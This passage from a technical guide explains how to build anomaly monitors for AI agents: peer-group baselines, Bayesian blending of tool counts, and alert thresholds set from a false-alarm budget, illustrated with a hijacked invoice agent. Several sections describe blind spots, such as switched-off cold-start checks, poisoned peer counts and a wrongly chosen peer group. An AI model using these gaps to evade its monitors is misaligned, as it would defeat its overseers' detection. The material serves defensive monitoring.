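A monitoring system can also use evidence from a newcomer's peers. Microsoft's *Advanced threat detection with User and Entity Behavior Analytics (UEBA)* describes how Sentinel, a security monitoring product, does this for people. Sentinel ranks each user's 20 closest peers by the security groups and mailing lists they share, and gives small groups more weight. In the usual form of this weighting, a group of 40 in a company of 1,000 has a weight of ln(1,000/40), or 3.2, while a mailing list that includes everyone has a weight of zero.

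One of Microsoft's example searches looks for failed sign-ins from a country that is both new for the user and uncommon among the user's peers. The same two conditions work for agents. A new invoice agent's first purchase-order lookup is new for that agent, but the other invoice agents make them all day. Its first supplier export is new for its peers too. If the agent uses all six tools on its first day, the combined rule raises one alert, for the export, instead of six.

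Comparing a new agent with its peers is useful only if the agent is in the right group. If the company groups the invoice agent with everything in finance, its peers include agents that export data every day, and the supplier export no longer stands out.

### Checks that need no history

Some risk signals work on an agent's first day, before it has any history. Microsoft lists six signals that can mark an agent as risky, and only two of them, unfamiliar resources and a jump in sign-ins, compare the agent with its own past. The other four are a failed attempt to reach something the agent isn't authorized to use, a sign-in on behalf of a user already considered risky, a match with known attack patterns, and an administrator's confirmation that the agent is compromised.

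All six are offline detections, meaning that Microsoft calculates them after the event. Microsoft says they can take up to 48 hours to appear in its reports. That is too late to stop an export, and an agent that exists for one job may be gone by then.

Checks on what an agent is allowed to do depend on sensible permissions, and the invoice agent's permissions are too broad to stop the supplier export. Missing data can also weaken these checks. *agentnorm* treats a call as permitted if it has no record of whose data the call touched, because its developers consider a false accusation worse than a miss. If a team never supplies that information, the check can't find anything.

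### Choosing a treatment for each signal

*agentnorm* chooses a treatment for each signal separately. If an entitlement settles the question, the library checks the entitlement and needs no history. If the signal is comparable across agents, it borrows evidence from them. If neither applies, it switches the check off and reports this. Applied to a new invoice agent, the rule might give these results:

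| Signal | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whose data the agent opens | Check the entitlement | The principal's permissions settle it |
| First use of a tool | Borrow from other invoice agents | They do the same job |
| Result size | Borrow from agents that use the same tool | The tool largely determines the size |
| Order of the calls | Borrow from agents with the same version | They follow the same instructions |
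| Calls per run | Borrow from other invoice agents | Each makes about 40 |
| Time of day | Switch off | It depends on when each agent's invoices arrive |

The library would instead switch off the calls-per-run check for every newcomer, which makes sense if the only available comparison is between agents that sort requests and agents that write reports. But whether a signal is comparable depends on the peer group as well as the signal. The company has 40 invoice agents with similar workloads, so a new invoice agent can borrow their baseline for calls per run.

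If a result doesn't list the missing checks, an analyst could read "no anomaly" as a sign that the run was normal. *agentnorm* lists the affected checks beside its verdict, but its documentation is inconsistent about which ones are affected. According to the description of the rule, new agents borrow evidence for the order of calls and for new tools, but a sample result lists both checks as unavailable. A team that uses the library should test what its own version does.

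### What a switched-off check misses

In the developers' synthetic test, this caution led *agentnorm* to miss all 1,000 runs with bursts or extra calls by agents with no history. It caught nearly all such runs when the agent had a history. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate without a history has an upper limit of 0.4%.

An agent that reads every supplier's record, one at a time, produces this kind of burst. If hijackings were spread evenly over the company's agents, about one in five would hit an agent in its cold start, and the library would miss nearly all of those that showed up only as extra calls. If attackers targeted new agents, more than one in five would hit an agent in its cold start.

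The developers say that the library still caught all five families of generated attacks after they fixed the false alarms. They concede that these attacks were easy, since the library caught all of them at every setting they tried. The result therefore provides little information about attacks that only the missing checks could find.

Even so, alerts from the rate detector were weak evidence of a problem, because it flagged more than half of the unseen agent's harmless runs. Switching it off therefore loses less detection than it might seem to, and a crude limit can recover some of that loss. If the company multiplies the invoice agents' usual 40 calls per run by AWS's multiple of three, the limit is 120. A new agent that reads 500 suppliers' records in one run will exceed that limit, but one that makes ten extra calls will not.

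### Limiting what newcomers can do

When monitoring is weak, the company can limit the damage a new agent could cause. Access policies based on risk scores don't do this by themselves. Microsoft describes a policy that automatically blocks agents with a high risk level, and that level is the only condition such a policy can use. An agent without a baseline can't deviate from one, so the policy won't block it unless it triggers one of the other signals.

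Narrower permissions protect the company even if the monitoring finds nothing. For its first ten days, a new invoice agent could be allowed to read invoices and queue small payments, but not to use the export tool. The company can leave that restriction in place if the agent never needs the tool. If the agent is given access later, its baseline will include no examples of normal exports, so the team should record the wider permission as a change point and review the first few exports.

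Human approval lets the agent do its whole job from the start, but takes staff time. Suppose eight of the 40 invoice agents are new at a time, and each queues 40 payments a day. Approving all 320 payments at one minute each would take more than five hours a day, and the clerks would probably stop reading them carefully. If the company requires approval only for large payments and payments to new recipients, and these make up 5% of the total, the clerks have 16 to check each day. Approval is most useful for actions like these, which are hard to undo and rare enough for a person to examine properly.

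### When a newcomer leaves its cold start

A fixed date is the easiest way to end the cold start, but it doesn't account for how active the agent has been. After two weeks, the invoice agent has made 2,800 calls, while an agent that runs once a week has completed two runs. Using a call count instead can end the cold start too early. The invoice agent makes its first ten calls in under 30 seconds, which is too short to show how its work varies.

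Microsoft's check on unfamiliar sign-ins avoids both problems. It stays off for at least five days, and longer if the system hasn't yet gathered enough information about the user. For agents, a team might similarly require a minimum number of days and a minimum number of runs.

The right number of runs depends on what the team wants to know. A list of familiar tools may be nearly complete after a few days. The team can check this with the Good-Turing estimate, counting each tool once per run. It can rely on the list when the estimated chance of a new tool is low enough. A research agent that keeps finding new websites may never reach that point for its list of sites.

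Alert thresholds need much more data. To set a threshold that only one harmless run in 500 should exceed, *agentnorm* needs at least 500 harmless runs, and it warns the user if it has fewer. One invoice agent makes five runs a day, so it would need 100 days, twice the average agent's life. The 40 invoice agents together make 500 runs in two and a half days. A single agent may therefore have to use its peers' threshold for as long as it exists, even after its own list of tools has become reliable.

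An attack in a new agent's first week may have become part of its baseline, so the team should compare that baseline with those of the agent's peers before relying on it. If 20 new agents arrive each day and one in ten has used a tool that none of its peers use, the team will have about two agents to review each day.

Entities can also return to a cold start. Microsoft may put a user back into learning mode after a long absence. Datadog's rules for new values drop any value that has not appeared for a set number of days, and raise an alert when it returns. Sumo Logic's similar rules keep data for at most 90 days. A quarter lasts 90 to 92 days, so the auditors' quarterly export would look new almost every time.

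A cold start can end gradually. If a newcomer has suitable peers, the system can shift a little weight from their history to the newcomer's own with each observation.

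## Blending peer-group evidence with an entity's own history

For a choice between categories, such as tools, the formula that blends a new agent's history with that of its peers is

p_k = (n_k + κπ_k) / (n + κ)

where p_k is the probability that the agent's next call goes to tool k. The agent has made n calls so far, n_k of them to tool k, and π_k is that tool's share of the peers' calls. The *prior strength* κ (the Greek letter kappa) is the number of the agent's own calls that the peers' evidence is worth.

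### Blending tool counts

The formula is well known from search engines. Zhai and Lafferty (2002), in *Two-Stage Language Models for Information Retrieval*, used it to estimate how likely a document is to contain each word. A short document gives little evidence, so they mixed its word counts with the word frequencies of the whole collection. With agents, the document becomes one agent's history and the collection becomes the peers' calls. The derivation has four steps:

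1. The agent has an unknown long-run share θ_k for each tool. The peers suggest which sets of shares are plausible. A *Dirichlet distribution*, which describes uncertainty about shares that add up to 1, gives each set a density proportional to the product of θ_k^(κπ_k − 1) over all tools.
2. If the calls are independent, the probability of the agent's actual calls is proportional to the product of θ_k^(n_k).
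3. Multiplying the two gives the product of θ_k^(n_k + κπ_k − 1). This is another Dirichlet distribution, with n_k + κπ_k in place of κπ_k.
4. The mean of θ_k in a Dirichlet distribution is the tool's own parameter divided by the sum of all the parameters. The π_k add up to 1 and the n_k add up to n, so the sum is n + κ and the mean is the blend above.

*A Polya Urn Document Language Model for Improved Information Retrieval* (2015) explains the prior's parameters as pseudo-counts. With κ = 50, a new agent starts as if it had already made 50 calls in its peers' proportions. After n calls, its own history has a weight of n/(n + κ), which is zero at the start, 50% after 50 calls and 90% after 450. A simpler method gives the agent's history a fixed weight, say 70%, but then a history of ten calls gets as much weight as one of 10,000.

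The constant α in the earlier surprisal formula is a special case of this blending, in which every tool has the same peer share. With 50 tools, setting α = 1 is equivalent to setting κ = 50 and each peer share to 2%. Real peers rarely use every tool equally, so using their actual shares changes the scores. The table shows this for two tools that the agent has never used, with κ = 50.

| Tool's share of peers' calls | Score on the agent's first call | Score after 450 calls to other tools | Score if the agent then uses it again at once |
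|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.6 bits | 9.0 bits | 8.0 bits |
| 0.01% | 13.3 bits | 16.6 bits | 9.0 bits |

The agent has used neither tool, but the one its peers hardly use scores 7.6 bits higher. After 450 calls without either tool, both probabilities have fallen to a tenth of what they were, which adds 3.3 bits to each score.

In the last column, one real call to the rare tool far outweighs the peers' 0.005 pseudo-calls, so a second call scores almost as low as a second call to the common tool. This is a weakness because, if the first call was an attack, including it in the baseline makes a repeat look much less unusual. Keeping flagged events out of the baseline therefore matters most for tools that the peers rarely use.

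### When the peers have never used the tool either

None of the 40 invoice agents uses the export tool, so its share of their calls is zero and a new agent's first export would have infinite surprisal. The remedy is to apply the same formula one level up and blend the group's counts with those of the whole fleet:

π_k = (N_k + κ_g · f_k) / (N + κ_g)

Here N_k and N are the group's counts, f_k is the tool's share of all calls in the fleet, and κ_g is the weight of the fleet's evidence, measured in group calls. The group's counts should leave out the agent the system is scoring, or its calls will count twice.

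Suppose the invoice agents made 240,000 calls in the past 30 days, none of them exports. The fleet made six million calls, of which 1,800, or 0.03%, were exports. If κ_g is 1,000, the group's share for exports is 0.3/241,000, or about one call in 800,000. At 8,000 calls a day, the 40 agents together would make about one export every 100 days, which is plausible for something the auditors want once a quarter.

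Some tools will be new to the whole fleet, so the top level needs a small reserve of probability for them. *Bayesian Models Applied to Cyber Security Anomaly Detection Problems* (Perusquía, Griffin and Villa, 2020) describes a rule that provides this reserve, based on the *Dirichlet process*, a model for categories whose full list nobody knows in advance. After N calls, the next call repeats a known tool with a probability proportional to that tool's count. With probability θ/(N + θ), it is instead drawn from a separate distribution that covers new tools. If θ is 6, the reserve after six million calls is about one in a million. The Good-Turing estimate would give the same figure if six tools appeared exactly once in the fleet's log. If all unused tools are treated as one category, the score does not depend on how many there are.

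| Call by a new invoice agent | Where the evidence comes from | Score on its first call | Score after 450 calls without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a purchase order | The invoice agents | 2.3 bits | 5.6 bits |
| Export the supplier table | The whole fleet | 19.6 bits | 22.9 bits |
| Use a tool that nobody has used | The reserve | 27.8 bits | 31.2 bits |

When the company reset an agent's baseline without using peer data, a familiar call and an export both scored 5.6 bits. With the blend, their scores differ by 17 bits, starting with the first call.

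High surprisal can still mean only that an agent's work is varied, as with the agent that serves 1,000 customers equally often. Perusquía and colleagues describe a method that Heard and Rubin-Delanchy developed for connections between computers. It avoids this problem by adding up the probabilities of all items that are no more likely than the one observed. The 1,000 customers are equally likely, so the total is 1 and the call is not surprising at all. For the supplier export, the total stays close to one in 800,000.

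Borrowing peer-group evidence also lets one compromised agent distort the scores of others. If a hijacked invoice agent makes 2,000 exports in a day and they all enter the group's counts, the first export by any new invoice agent scores 6.9 bits instead of 19.6. Counting at most five calls a day from each agent to a new tool keeps the score at 15.5 bits.

The newcomer's own calls can do similar damage faster. At 200 calls a day, an agent's own history outweighs 50 pseudo-calls within hours. If somebody hijacks it on its first morning and 40 of its first 200 calls are exports, the next export scores only 2.6 bits. The system should therefore also keep a score based on the peers alone, which would still be 19.6 bits for that export.

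### Blending daily counts

Shares don't measure how much an agent does. For a daily count, such as the number of refunds an agent issues, the system can assume a *Poisson distribution*, which describes how many events occur in a day if they happen independently at a fixed average rate λ. The system can represent the peers' evidence about λ as a *Gamma distribution* with parameters a and b, which has mean a/b and standard deviation (√a)/b.

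The derivation follows the same pattern as before. The Gamma density is proportional to λ^(a−1) · e^(−bλ). If the agent has issued S refunds in m days, the probability of those counts is proportional to λ^S · e^(−mλ). The product is another Gamma density, with parameters a + S and b + m, so the new estimate of the rate is

(a + S) / (b + m)

The parameter b plays the same role as κ does for shares. It is the weight given to the peers' evidence, measured in days of the agent's own history.

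Suppose a customer-service agent joins a group whose members issue an average of 20 refunds a day, and it issues 60 on its first day. The right conclusion depends on how much the members differ from each other. The last column of the table gives the chance of such a first day, allowing for uncertainty about the newcomer's rate.

| Peer group | Standard deviation of members' rates | Estimate after the first day | Estimate after ten days at 60 | Chance of 60 or more on the first day |
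|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose: Gamma(4, 0.2) | 10 | 53 | 59 | 1 in 240 |
| Tight: Gamma(40, 2) | 3.2 | 33 | 53 | 1 in 40 million |

In the loose group, some agents regularly issue 35 or 40 refunds a day, so the newcomer may just be busy. The peers' evidence carries only as much weight as a fifth of a day of the newcomer's own data, and the estimate moves most of the way to 60. In the tight group, nearly all agents average between 14 and 26. A count of 60 is then more likely to be an odd day than a sign of a high rate, so the estimate moves less and the day is far more suspicious. After ten days at 60, even the newcomer in the tight group has an estimate of 53, and the high count will soon count as normal under the blend.

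The figure of one in 40 million should not be taken literally, because it assumes that refunds occur independently. An agent that approves a batch of 40 refunds can reach 60 with a single extra batch. For such an agent, the system should count batches or use a distribution with more variation than the Poisson allows.

### Estimating the prior strength from the peers

The prior strength should reflect how much the peers differ, and the team can measure this. Setting a prior from the data of similar entities is called *empirical Bayes*. Minka (2000), in *Estimating a Dirichlet distribution*, gives several methods. The quickest rests on the variance of a tool's share from one agent to the next, which in a Dirichlet distribution is π(1 − π)/(1 + κ). Rearranging gives

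κ = π(1 − π) / variance − 1

Suppose a tool accounts for 20% of the group's calls on average. The table shows the prior strength for three groups with different amounts of variation, and how that strength affects the scores.

| Standard deviation of the tool's share among peers | κ | Weight of an agent's own history after 200 calls | Score for a different tool with a 2% peer share, after 450 calls without it |
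|---|---|---|---|
| 16.3 percentage points | 5 | 98% | 12.2 bits |
| 5.6 percentage points | 50 | 80% | 9.0 bits |
| 1.8 percentage points | 500 | 29% | 6.6 bits |

The estimates differ slightly from tool to tool. Minka reports that the statistician Gerd Ronning suggested averaging their logarithms. The same approach works for daily counts. If the members' rates have mean M and variance V, then b is M/V and a is M²/V. With a mean of 20, a variance of 100 gives the loose group above and a variance of 10 gives the tight one.

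The method underestimates κ when agents have short histories. If forty agents had identical habits and each made 40 calls, using a particular tool 20% of the time on average, their observed shares for that tool would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 6.3 percentage points. The formula would then give a κ of 39, although the correct value for identical agents is infinite. The team should use only agents with long histories or choose a method that works from the counts and so allows for chance.

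One such method is *leave-one-out* estimation, which Zhai and Lafferty used. It removes one call at a time and asks how well the blend predicts it from the remaining calls. The best κ is the one that maximises

Σ n_ik · log[(n_ik − 1 + κπ_k) / (n_i − 1 + κ)]

where n_ik is agent i's count for tool k, n_i is its total, and the sum runs over all agents and tools. Zhai and Lafferty solved this with a standard numerical method that converged every time.

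Zhai and Lafferty obtained values of 641, 792 and 720 on three collections of documents. The average document in the first collection had 446 words, so its own words had a weight of only 41%. They found no clear relationship between the value and the length of the documents or the size of the vocabulary. A company should therefore estimate κ for each peer group rather than copy it from elsewhere, least of all from document collections, whose vocabularies contain hundreds of thousands of words.

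For agents, leave-one-out also needs to leave out whole runs rather than single calls. If an agent opens one customer's folder 40 times in a run and only one call is left out, the other 39 predict it almost perfectly. The agent's own history then looks much more useful for predicting the next run than it is, and the estimated κ is too low.

Minka also shows a shortcut for cases with very many possible items, such as websites. If t items appear exactly once in one agent's n calls, the leave-one-out estimate satisfies

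κ / (κ + n) ≈ t / n

The right-hand side is the Good-Turing estimate. The research agent with 12 such sites in 400 calls has a κ of about 12, so about 3% of the blend's probability comes from the peers. The shortcut assumes that the peers use the items roughly equally, which is rarely true of tools.

### Forgetting old calls without forgetting the peers

If the system stores the agent's counts and the peers' pseudo-counts as one number, n_k + κπ_k, and multiplies it by a decay factor every day, the peers' evidence fades along with the agent's own. The documentation for *EmpiricalBayesDirichletClassifier*, part of the open-source library bayesianbandits, describes how the library corrects for this by adding back enough of the prior after each decay to keep the peers' contribution constant. Storing and decaying the agent's counts separately, then adding κπ_k only when scoring a call, gives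 the same result.

This also solves the problem of the invoice agent that returned after a 180-day pause, when a familiar tool and a new one scored almost the same, at 5.5 and 5.7 bits. With κ = 50 and the peers' evidence intact, a familiar tool scores 2.3 bits and an export 19.6, the same as for a new agent.

The same library re-estimates the prior as data arrive. According to its documentation, the peers' shares settle quickly even from a bad starting point, while κ settles more slowly, and the shares are what matter for predictions. That may be true for common events, but for a tool the agent has never used, changing κ from 5 to 500 lowers the score by 5.6 bits in the previous table. A novelty detector should therefore not rely on κ until its estimate has settled.

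### How a wrong group hides or invents anomalies

On an agent's first call, n is zero, so κ cancels out of the formula and the score depends only on the peers' shares. No choice of κ can therefore correct for a badly chosen peer group on that call.

Suppose the company groups a new invoice agent with all 100 finance agents, including the 30 that export data. Exports make up 0.3% of this group's calls, so the new agent's first export scores 8.4 bits instead of 19.6. The wrong group makes the export look about 2,400 times more likely. The error fades slowly because the correction comes only from the agent's own calls, none of which are exports. With κ = 50, a first export would score 16.3 bits only after 12,000 calls, or 60 days, which is longer than the average agent lasts.

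The opposite error is to treat normal behaviour as anomalous. Suppose the company groups the same agent with report writers, for whom purchase-order lookups make up 0.001% of calls. Its first lookup scores 16.6 bits, and its other ordinary tools may score as high. These scores fall quickly with repeated use. If the agent repeats the lookup five calls later, it scores 5.8 bits with κ = 50 and 9.0 bits with κ = 500. False anomalies are also easier to catch than hidden ones because they produce alerts that somebody can investigate.

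A low κ can be a sign of a mixed peer group. If 40 of the 100 finance agents devote 20% of their calls to purchase-order lookups and the other 60 never make any, the variance formula gives a κ of about 7. A team that finds a κ this low should look for subgroups before borrowing evidence from the group.

### Groups based on roles

The most obvious peers are entities with the same job, department or manager. Companies keep these labels for employees in a staff directory. *Who Do I Belong To?* (Lin, 2016), written by the then chief data scientist at the vendor Exabeam, reports that in Exabeam's experience each field was filled in for only 50% to 90% of users. People without a label have no peers, and labels go out of date when people change projects.

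Most people belong to several groups, and an action that is normal in one may be unusual in another. In Lin's example, an action is normal for the Engineering department and for support engineers, but unusual for the US-West office. Someone in three groups may get more scrutiny than someone in one. Small groups also trigger more alerts because they contain fewer examples of legitimate behaviour.

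Exabeam's answer was to weight each group by how closely the user's past behaviour matched that of its members. If a user moved from engineering to presales, the engineering group would gradually get less weight. The company could also drop any group whose members had too little in common. Lin gives no measurements of how much this helped. The weighting also depends on past behaviour, which a newcomer doesn't have.

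Weighting can also go wrong for rare tools, because a looser group can almost entirely determine the score despite having a small weight. Suppose the system gives the invoice group a weight of 90% and the whole finance group 10%. Including the finance group raises the probability of an export to 0.03%, which lowers the score from 19.6 bits to 11.7.

Roles may work better as peer groups for agents than for people. A company creates each agent from a set of instructions, a list of tools and a model version, and can record all three before the agent's first call. Agents with the same instructions and tools are natural peers. The role label still needs checking, since two agents called "assistant" may have nothing in common.

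### Groups based on behaviour

*Clustering* groups entities by similar past behaviour, regardless of job title. Perusquía and colleagues describe work by Metelli and Heard that clusters users by the computers they connect to, then predicts new connections partly from how often other members of a user's cluster have used the computer in question. Clustering can find groups that no directory lists, such as two departments that share a system. But it can't place an agent that has not yet made a call, so a new agent has to start in a group based on its role and can move to a cluster later.

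*Peer-group Behaviour Analytics of Windows Authentications Events Using Hierarchical Bayesian Modelling* (Hawryluk, Hoeltgebaum and colleagues, 2022) compared role-based groups with clusters, using a real company's login records. The records covered 27 days and employees in one country. Securonix funded the study. The researchers counted how many different machines each user successfully logged in to each hour. They were looking for sudden increases, because an intruder exploring a network often tries many machines.

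They fitted their models to the first 20 days and tested them on the last seven, with 7,504 users and 439,689 hourly counts in the test. The role-based groups came from 12 divisions in the personnel records. Four clustering methods provided the alternatives:

- One predicted each user's counts over time and clustered the prediction errors.
- Two compressed the table of which users connect to which machines into a few numbers per user, and then clustered those numbers with *k-means*, which puts each user in the nearest cluster, or with a *Gaussian mixture*, which fits a set of bell-shaped clusters.
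- The last made a similar compression after adjusting for how active each user was and how popular each machine was.

Six Poisson models, each more detailed than the last, then predicted the normal count. The system raised an alert when a count exceeded the upper limit of the model's 99% prediction interval. The table shows the share of test counts that raised an alert, first using the personnel groups and then using the eight clusters from the Gaussian mixture.

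| What the predicted count depends on | Personnel groups | Gaussian mixture clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: one rate for everybody | 1.10% | 1.10% |
| Hour and day | 0.70% | 0.70% |
| Group | 0.70% | 0.69% |
| Group, hour and day | 0.63% | 0.63% |
| Group, hour, day and login method | 0.60% | 0.57% |
| The same, with the effects of the login method linked across groups | 0.61% | 0.57% |

The fall from 1.10% to 0.57% means about 2,300 fewer alerts a week, or 360 a day instead of 690. However, the hour and day alone account for three quarters of that reduction. In the table, the clusters beat the personnel groups by at most 0.04 percentage points, or about 25 alerts a day. Hawryluk and colleagues suggest that people in the same division don't necessarily connect to the same machines, and that some change divisions on paper but keep their old work. Because the difference is so small and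 comes from one company's data, the main advantage of clustering is probably that it works when personnel records are missing or poor.

Fewer alerts are an improvement only if the detector still catches attacks. The study couldn't check this because, as Hawryluk and colleagues list among the limitations in their slides, they did not know of any real threats in the data. They preferred the models with the fewest alerts, but a model that never raised an alert would meet that standard best. Some evidence suggests that the better models did more than widen their limits. The most detailed model with Gaussian mixture clusters ranked first on a standard estimate of how accurately a model would predict new data. Even so, better prediction doesn't show whether an hour that is unusual for a user is an attack or an unusual piece of work.

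The study is also weaker evidence for blending than its title suggests. Its models estimate rates for each group but not for each user, so a user's own history never gradually replaces the group's. Only the final model linked the groups, through its treatment of login methods, and that link didn't reduce alerts further. The cold start was part of the motivation for the study, but the researchers dropped users with fewer than ten observations in the first 20 days, which removed many of the users who most needed peer-group evidence.

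The large effect of the hour and day may not carry over to agents, because many of them run when work arrives. Clustering may be most useful for checking the role labels. If an agent labelled "invoices" ends up in a cluster of report writers, either the label is wrong or the agent is doing something it shouldn't.

### Latent factors instead of groups

Roles and clusters assign each entity to a single group, which doesn't suit an agent that handles invoices but also writes a weekly report. *Poisson factorisation* lets each agent resemble several kinds of peer to different degrees. It comes from recommender systems, which predict what someone will like from the choices of similar people.

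The method gives each agent a few non-negative scores u_1, u_2, ..., one for each feature, and gives each dataset matching scores v_1, v_2, .... The expected number of times the agent opens the dataset is u_1v_1 + u_2v_2 + ..., which is high if both score highly on the same feature. The system finds the scores that best fit the log without anyone defining the features, which may turn out to reflect something like a department or a type of work. Perusquía and colleagues describe how Turcotte and others used this method in 2016 to compare computer users with their peers.

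Suppose there are two features, roughly "handles invoices" and "exports data". An established invoice agent scores 2 and 0.1 on them, the purchase-order table scores 1 and 0.02, and an export archive scores 0.001 and 0.5. Multiplying the agent's scores by the matching scores for each resource and adding the results gives expected access counts of 2.002 for the table and 0.052 for the archive. The chance of at least one access is 1 − e^(−expected count), or 86% for the table and 5% for the archive.

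A new agent has no scores. In *Graph link prediction in computer networks using Poisson matrix factorisation*, Sanna Passino, Turcotte and Heard (2020) dealt with this by adding terms for known attributes, such as a user's job title and a computer's location. The system learns from existing users how strongly managers, for example, tend to connect to machines in a research laboratory. A new user then starts with the average of everyone's scores plus the terms for the user's own attributes. If the average agent in the example has scores of 0.3 and 0.3, a new agent has a 26% chance of accessing the purchase orders and a 14% chance of accessing the archive. If the system adds 1.5 expected accesses when an invoice agent is paired with purchase orders, a new invoice agent's chance of accessing them rises to 84%, while its chance of accessing the archive stays at 14%.

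Sanna Passino and colleagues tested this on login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory. They fitted the model to 56 days of activity by about 12,000 users and predicted which connections would appear in the next few weeks, when over 500 new users arrived. They used AUC to measure how well the model ranked connections that occurred above those that didn't.

| Connections predicted | AUC without attributes | AUC with attributes |
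|---|---|---|
| New users and the computers they log in from | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| New users and the computers they log in to | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| New computers that users log in from | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| New computers that users log in to | 0.82 | 0.83 |

The attributes greatly improved predictions of which computers people log in from, but hardly improved predictions of which computers they log in to. Sanna Passino and colleagues explain that a few popular servers receive most logins, so a model based only on server popularity already predicts well. People log in from a much wider variety of computers, so knowing where someone works helps predict which one they will use. The same may be true of agents. If every agent in the fleet uses the same mail server, the peer group adds little to predictions about mail server use but may greatly improve predictions about which customer folders an agent will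 use.

Job title was the most informative user attribute. Removing it lowered the AUC for all connections in the first network by 0.054, compared with 0.030 for location. The first attribute to record for agents is therefore probably their equivalent of a job title, such as the set of instructions they run on.

This test did include known attacks, because the laboratory's own security team was trying to break in at the time. Adding the attributes improved detection of the team's logins, again mainly for the computers that users log in from. This is stronger evidence than a fall in alerts, although it comes from one exercise at one organisation. The high AUCs for predicting connections are less impressive than they look, since the model only had to distinguish real connections from randomly chosen pairs that never occurred. An intruder's connections are not random and may look much more like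 a colleague's.

The invented company doesn't need factorisation for its tools. An invoice agent uses the same five tools as its 39 peers, so blending its history with that of its role-based group is already enough to distinguish a lookup from an export. Factorisation is more useful for datasets or websites, where each agent accesses only a few of thousands of items. Factorisation also makes alerts harder to explain. An analyst can check the statement that none of the 40 invoice agents has ever exported the supplier table, but has no way to check a low score on an unnamed feature.

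## Setting alert thresholds from a false-alarm budget

With any baseline, the team has to decide how high a score must be to raise an alert. Nearly all alerts can be false even when the threshold seems strict, because harmless events vastly outnumber attacks.

### Why rare attacks make most alerts false

The invented company's agents make 200,000 calls a day. Suppose two of these calls are malicious, and the detector flags 80% of malicious calls and 0.1% of harmless ones. On an average day it raises 200 false alerts and 1.6 real ones, so fewer than one alert in 100 is real. In general, the share of alerts that are real, called the *precision*, is

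precision = π·d / (π·d + (1 − π)·f)

where π is the prevalence, d is the share of attacks the detector flags and f is the share of harmless events it flags. At the company, π is one in 100,000. Raising d from 80% to 100% would lift the precision from 0.8% to only 1%, while cutting f to a tenth would lift it to 7.4%.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies this arithmetic to a small office network that produced a million log records a day, 20 of them from two intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson doubted that any detector could reach the lower rate and still catch half of the intrusions. He also believed that a security officer who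 kept finding false alarms would learn to ignore all alarms, even if there were few enough to investigate.

Precision can still be low when attacks are much more common. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reports a precision of 7.6% for a detector with an AUC of 0.879 when 2% of sessions were attacks.

It is better to start from the number of false alerts that analysts can handle. If the company's analysts have time for 10 a day, the detector can flag at most one harmless call in 20,000. If it still caught 80% of attacks, about one alert in seven would be real.

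A tighter false-alarm budget will probably catch fewer attacks, since it requires a higher threshold. In the *agentnorm* test with results thirty times their usual size, tightening the false-alarm limit from 20% of runs to 1% cut detection from 67.1% to 26.1%. *agentnorm*'s developers point out that an infinitely high threshold would meet any budget, so meeting one is no evidence of good detection.

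### From a budget to a threshold

The procedure has four steps:

1. Fix the budget, which is the number of false alerts a day that the analysts can investigate.
2. Choose the unit to score, such as a call or a run, and divide the budget by the number of units in a day. This gives the allowed false-positive rate.
3. Set aside a calibration set of harmless events that played no part in fitting the baseline, and score them.
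4. Set the threshold at the score that only the allowed share of these events exceeds.

The budget is an average. Even if false alerts arrive independently, an average of 10 a day means 16 or more on about one day in 20, so the analysts need some spare time.

The choice of unit changes the allowed rate considerably. The table assumes that all the company's agents make 40 calls per run, as the invoice agent does.

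| Unit scored | Number a day | Allowed false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Call | 200,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Run | 5,000 | 1 in 500 |
| One agent's whole day | 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

Scoring whole runs doesn't have to delay alerts. If a run's score is the highest score of any of its calls, the system can raise an alert as soon as one call crosses the threshold. An odd run with a dozen high-scoring calls also raises only one alert, instead of using up the whole day's budget. Longer runs have more chances to contain a high score, so agents with very different run lengths need separate thresholds.

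The team has to keep the calibration events out of the baseline. A baseline fits the events it was built from better than new ones, so a threshold based on those events would be too low. The team should hold out whole runs, preferably from the most recent days, since live events also come after the fitting data.

If the calibration set is one day's 200,000 harmless calls, the last step is to sort their scores and set the threshold at the eleventh highest, so that ten calls exceed it. Ties can make this impossible. If 50 first uses of a tool share the top score, any threshold flags either all 50 or none. The team then needs another measure to separate them, such as the size of the result.

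A simpler practice is to set the threshold at a fixed number of standard deviations above the mean. For measures of agents' costs, such as tokens per session, AWS recommends a warning at two standard deviations and a critical alert at three. If such a measure followed a normal distribution, 5,000 runs a day would produce about 114 alerts. About seven would be critical, which is within the budget. But in a very skewed distribution, up to 10% of runs can lie at least three standard deviations above the mean. That would produce up to 500 critical alerts a day, fifty times the budget.

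### How many harmless events a threshold needs

Setting a threshold that one harmless call in 20,000 should exceed requires scores from at least 20,000 harmless calls. With fewer, the best available threshold is the highest score in the set, and harmless calls will exceed it too often. *agentnorm* uses this maximum when it has too little data. An example in its documentation sets a threshold that one run in 500 should exceed from 75 runs. The next harmless run has a 1 in 76 chance of scoring higher than all 75, more than six times the intended rate.

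A single agent rarely lasts long enough to make 20,000 calls. Even if it did, the threshold would be imprecise because it would depend on one extreme score. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) quantifies this imprecision. If the n calibration events are independent and no scores tie, the true false-positive rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is (n + 1) times the intended rate, rounded down. The table applies this result to a budget of 10 false alerts a day.

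| Calibration calls | Time for one agent to make them | Time for the whole fleet | Average false alerts a day, for 90% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 100 days | 2.4 hours | 0.5 to 30 |
| 200,000 | 2.7 years | 1 day | 5.4 to 15.7 |
| 2,000,000 | 27 years | 10 days | 8.4 to 11.7 |

Calls in the same run are correlated, so the real ranges are wider. Ten days of the fleet's calls would be a sensible minimum for the company, which is far more calls than any single agent could provide.

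Pooling the fleet's calls assumes that harmless scores follow the same distribution for every agent. If they don't, the company still gets about 10 false alerts a day, but some agents raise far more of them than others. Suppose 100 research agents open so many new websites that they produce nearly all the highest scores, and the pooled threshold is 22 bits. The research agents then raise nearly all the false alerts, while a new invoice agent's first supplier export scores 19.6 bits and raises no alert.

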